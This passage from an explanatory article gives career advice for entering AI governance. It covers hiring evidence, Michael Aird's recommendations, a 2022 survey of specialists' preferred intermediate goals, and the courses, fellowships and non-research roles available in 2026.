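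However, applying for many jobs may not help much if the employers don't know the applicant. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organisations are short of senior staff to supervise newcomers, so they hire very selectively. They are persuaded most by having worked with a candidate or by a strong reference from someone they trust, and less by interviews, credentials and even publications.

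This supports an 80,000 Hours adviser who sums up career advice as "get good, be known". The adviser wants young people to work on rare, valuable skills where others can see the results, instead of treating a job as the goal. The same adviser also recommends applying for jobs one may not be qualified for, as a test of fit, so the adviser and Aird disagree mainly about how to spend most of the time. Suppose a project with a respected mentor would raise someone's chance per application from 1% to 5%. She would then need 20 applications on average to get an offer, instead of 100. If each takes three hours, the project saves her 240 hours of applications, or six weeks of full-time work.

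Choosing the right project is difficult, and free work doesn't always lead to a job. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of courses, events and volunteering, including website redesigns for two organisations. Marais ended with promising leads but no confirmed paid work. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, commented that applicants should clearly demonstrate success in the kind of work they want to be hired for, which usually doesn't mean writing in public.

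Most of this evidence concerns technical and generalist jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no current public information about what AI governance organisations want from applicants, and MATS Research interviewed relatively few people in that area. Someone who wants to work in AI governance therefore has little information for estimating her odds, and she may learn more from a first batch of applications than from anything she can read.

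## Advice on entering AI governance

Aird put his reading advice for AI governance in a comment beneath the 2022 list. He mainly suggested the governance track of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course of readings and small discussion groups. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is about as good as people at everything.) He thought most people would find it an exceptionally good introduction, and said they could work through the readings alone when the course wasn't running.

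A past participant replied that more than 95% of the course's value for them had come from the reading. They wanted more people to feel able to study alone, and didn't mean to criticize the discussions. This is one person's impression, and groups also help people finish the reading and meet others in the field. Aird said in 2023 that the course was especially good with a group and a facilitator.

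The comment also links to a 2021 overview of organisations to apply to, and to *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, a list by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. Aird recommended the list above any other public one in the field, but he thought some of its ideas were low priority and weakly argued for, at least for someone concerned mainly with existential risk. He didn't say which ideas he meant, and a newcomer would struggle to tell without asking a potential mentor.

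Parts of the 2022 list began as an email, which Aird reproduces in *Some resources I think might be useful to the kinds of people…*. He sent it to candidates who had got quite far in applying for research jobs and fellowships on his AI team before being turned down. In it, he mentions fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as a possible fit for them. When he posted the email on the Forum, he added that most people interested in AI governance or technical safety should take the relevant track of the course. He later marked the post as fully superseded by the 2022 list.

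Aird also collected writing on whether people in AI governance should focus on the European Union. He described *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU…?'* (2022) as a quick, low-effort post. It includes a guide to the main ways to influence EU AI policy and his proposal to study what policy work outside the US and China could achieve. The EU's AI Act was still a draft at the time, and interest in the question has grown since. "More EAs should consider working for the EU", a Forum post of 1 February 2026 that links to the collection, has 191 points, more than any of Aird's three main posts.

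### Impact first, then fit

In the 2023 interview, a host of Hear This Idea asked what someone interested in cybersecurity should do if it ranked 15th rather than fourth on a list of goals. Aird advised first discarding most options, because they would do little good or even harm, and then choosing among the rest mainly by personal fit. He thought people shouldn't choose between raising government spending on AI capabilities and raising it on AI safety based on which bill they would write better. But among the best 25 or so goals in AI governance, he thought fit probably matters more than rank.

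Aird also said people should choose among technical AI safety, AI governance and existential biological risk by fit. He thought one more person would be about equally valuable in each field, "very roughly speaking", but gave no calculation for this.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an average worker does 10 units of good a year on the best goal, 8 on the tenth best, and 0.1 on a goal that didn't make the shortlist. Someone half as good as average at the first and three times as good at the other two would do 5 units on the best goal, 24 on the tenth best, and only 0.3 on the discarded one. But if an average worker did 80 units on the best goal, she would do 40 there and should choose it despite her poor fit. Aird's rule therefore works when the goals on the shortlist differ less in value than people differ in fit.

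Nationality is part of a person's fit for a role. Aird described himself as slightly British, slightly Australian and very little American, so he had no comparative advantage in US national security work. He could eventually become an American citizen, but that might take too long. He also believed, without knowing the details, that regulations made it hard for foreign funders to send money to India, and that few people there were working on existential risk. An Indian with the right skills might therefore do useful work that an outside funder couldn't pay for.

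One of the hosts suggested working on whatever policy issue governments are currently ready to act on. Aird agreed up to a point, but was wary of people chasing these openings, which he compared to football at primary school, where every child runs after the ball and nobody is in position when it arrives. He argued that a funder can change its priorities fairly easily, whereas a person who stays in one job will be much better at it in four years. He wanted different people to become world class at different things, about 50 in total.

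### Changing fields

The hosts also asked about someone who had just written a master's thesis on Facebook's recommendation algorithms. Aird thought this was close enough to AI risk that the person might well be right to build on it. But he was wary of people who start with their current work and look for a version of it that is relevant to existential risk. He wanted them to spend at least 15 minutes imagining that all their projects had stopped, and to ask what they would do next with their skills. He thought undergraduates in particular overestimate their expertise and underestimate how quickly they could gain as much in another area. In his view, the case for staying in a field is strongest for someone who is 50 and leads it.

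Suppose a person has ten working years left, is twice as good in her current field as she would be in a new one, and would need two years to retrain. If the new field is ten times as valuable, switching gives 8 × 10 = 80 units of good and staying gives 10 × 2 = 20. If the new field is only one and a half times as valuable, switching gives 8 × 1.5 = 12, so she should stay.

The answer also depends on how much time she has. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Aird gave a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wouldn't have been shocked if it took five years, or 120. The date for a 50% chance was about 2042 in a survey of AI risk specialists that he had helped run, and about 2060 in another he cited, of machine learning researchers. His estimate is now dated, so anyone planning a career needs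 a newer forecast. If only the next three years matter, switching to a field five times as valuable is no longer worth two years of retraining, since it gives 5 units of value and staying gives 6. Over ten years, switching would give 40 and staying 20.

Because time seemed short, Aird was sceptical of gradual moves from one field to another. He thought some people should do PhDs, but that many start one because they don't know what else to do, without treating four years as a lot of time to give up. A host objected that entering a field with no knowledge of it is frightening. Aird replied that people can keep their jobs while they apply widely, read, go to conferences and try small projects at weekends, and need to leave only when they have something to go to.

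He also thought newcomers could reach the frontier of some topic quickly, because the field was young and its analyses didn't go very deep. He estimated that about 100 people worked in it, with another 300 or so in technical AI safety. This is probably the most outdated part of his advice, because many more people have since entered AI policy.

Aird suggested starting with Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" blog posts, which make the case for focusing on AI risk. The next readings were Sam Clarke's short overview of longtermist AI governance, a survey by Aird's own team, and the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, in that order. But he told listeners not to rely on reading alone. Much of the field's work is private because it is sensitive or unfinished, so people often need a job, an internship or personal contacts to find out about it.

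### What specialists wanted a funder to support

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* shows newcomers which goals people in the field took seriously in late 2022. The team contacted 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, commissioned the survey.

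An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. The team's example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents rated 53 such goals for AI governance on a scale from −3 to 3, based on how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on each for at least five years.

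Aird discussed the survey results with Hear This Idea. One of the most popular goals was to improve the security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world, since a treaty on AI would be hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Respondents also favoured better coordination among the leading AI labs, persuading more people at those labs that AGI poses massive threats, reducing the risk of war between great powers, and more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips. When respondents could suggest their own goals, several proposed supporting outside organisations that audit AI companies or their models. Respondents disliked more government spending on general AI research and development.

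Aird put the standard deviation of the ratings at about 1.3 points, though he wasn't sure he had calculated it correctly. He compared this to the difference between being a little excited and moderately excited, and thought it showed an acceptable amount of consensus. He may have slightly overstated the agreement, because two respondents picked at random would typically differ by nearly one and a half points. If all 107 people rated each goal, sampling error would make each average uncertain by about a quarter of a point either way, so small differences in rank mean little. Aird thought many respondents would put the top goal 12th and the 12th goal top, so someone enthusiastic about cybersecurity has good reason not to worry that it ranked 15th.

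The bigger problem for a job seeker is that respondents were rating a funder's spending, and were supposed to assume that Open Philanthropy would spend the money as sensibly as usual. Aird warned that extra money and an extra person can differ in value, because some goals absorb money more easily than people and others absorb people more easily than money. For example, he thought reducing great power conflict was fairly reliably good, but that making a difference there would probably be hard because the work is difficult and many people already want to do it. The team also left out most goals that involved building up the field or forecasting, so the absence of those goals from the favourites doesn't count against them.

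The respondents all belonged to, or knew, a small community whose members read each other's work, so some of their agreement may have been deference. One critic objected that surveys are no substitute for working out which intermediate goals to pursue by reasoning carefully backwards from the end goals. IAPS, the think tank Aird co-founded, later did some of that work. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, argues that the right policy objectives depend greatly on one's view of how the world could get through the transition to powerful AI. It focuses on takeover by misaligned AI, wars that result from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

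The survey also predates ChatGPT. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later wrote that it might have odd omissions as a result, but still worked as a "201 level" overview for people who already know the basics. Two training programmes had put it on their reading lists.

### Courses and fellowships in 2026

Newer resources have replaced most of those Aird linked in his comment. Members of the team behind AGI Safety Fundamentals founded the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, which renamed the course AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot last updated its *Governance Course* in April 2025 and now offers *Frontier AI Governance*, which is free and takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. If the participant's 95% figure applied here too, an hour of reading would be worth about eight times as much as an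 hour of discussion.

80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, from April 2026, lists 57 resources, including the BlueDot course.

| What Aird recommended in 2022 and 2023 | What a newcomer could use now |
|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, governance track | BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance |
| A 2021 overview of organisations | The organisations listed by 80,000 Hours, and its job board |
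| *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* | Past projects from SPAR and Future Impact Group, two part-time mentoring programmes |
| The survey of intermediate goals | The same survey, read alongside Delaney and colleagues |

Aird's links led mostly to longtermist writing and organisations. The 2026 list gives much more space to government, particularly in Washington. 80,000 Hours suggests reading the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan as a test of interest. It also suggests writing a short summary of a think tank report with a response, which is close to the first projects Aird suggested in 2021.

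Employers may also value this more than knowledge of the AI governance community. In a small set of interviews from about 2023, people hiring in the field said that junior researchers can spend too much effort learning who is working on what, which is easy to pick up later. They thought writing and concrete facts, such as how governments make decisions, could be underrated. All the organisations wanted people who could develop specific policy proposals.

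Fellowships now offer much of what Aird said independent research lacks. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* has up to 45 places and lasts three months, starting with two weeks in Washington. Fellows receive $18,000, or $24,000 if senior, and meet a mentor every week. More than half of the last cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks. Applicants don't need technical expertise or policy experience, but they may compete with people who have a lot of experience. One past fellow had been a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army.

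RAND's fellowship is longer. According to *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, an AI-written summary on an effective altruism opportunities board, it typically lasts six months, with renewals for up to three years, and pays fellows in the US between $40,000 and $200,000. 80,000 Hours says it lasts a year or more, so applicants may want to check with RAND. The center researches biological risks, computing power and the security of AI systems (RAND). The last two were popular subjects in the 2022 survey.

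Aird's point about nationality matters a good deal for these programmes. RAND's fellows must be able to get a government security clearance, which, according to the summary, is open only to US and UK citizens and people who have lived in the UK for at least 12 months. IAPS accepts remote fellows from many countries, but only people with the right to work in the US can spend the whole fellowship in Washington. 80,000 Hours lists the Talos Network's fellowship as an option for Europeans.

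### Jobs outside research

Most of Aird's advice is about research careers. In October 2025, a former technical researcher argued on the Forum that too few people in AI safety consider anything else. The writer had almost turned down a job as co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, but now considered taking it the best career move of their life. They recommended research management, grantmaking, advocacy, communications and running training programmes. Aird himself moved from research into management and grantmaking.

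The writer's main argument was that fellowships such as those at GovAI and IAPS get thousands of applicants for fewer than 30 places each, while far fewer people apply to be research or programme managers. They also expected AI to automate much research before it automates managing people. They made an exception for people with an outstanding research record, and for those who think research will matter most in the short time before AI can do it.

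Two readers asked for figures on how competitive the other jobs were. They suspected these jobs might be just as hard to get, because many people without a technical background want to work in AI safety. They may have been right, since the generalist jobs described in the previous section drew hundreds of applicants.

The shortage seems to be of people with management experience. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports the views of Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, on technical AI safety. Research managers are hard to find because they need both management experience and some familiarity with the research, and most people drawn to the field would rather do research themselves. Former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. People who have managed and grown a team of 30 or more are also in demand, even if they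 have little direct experience of AI.

A recent graduate has no such record, so her odds may be no better outside research. She can include both kinds of job in her first batch of applications and see where she gets further. IAPS has one track for research and another for practical policy work such as running workshops. Applicants who are unsure can express interest in both and let the institute decide.
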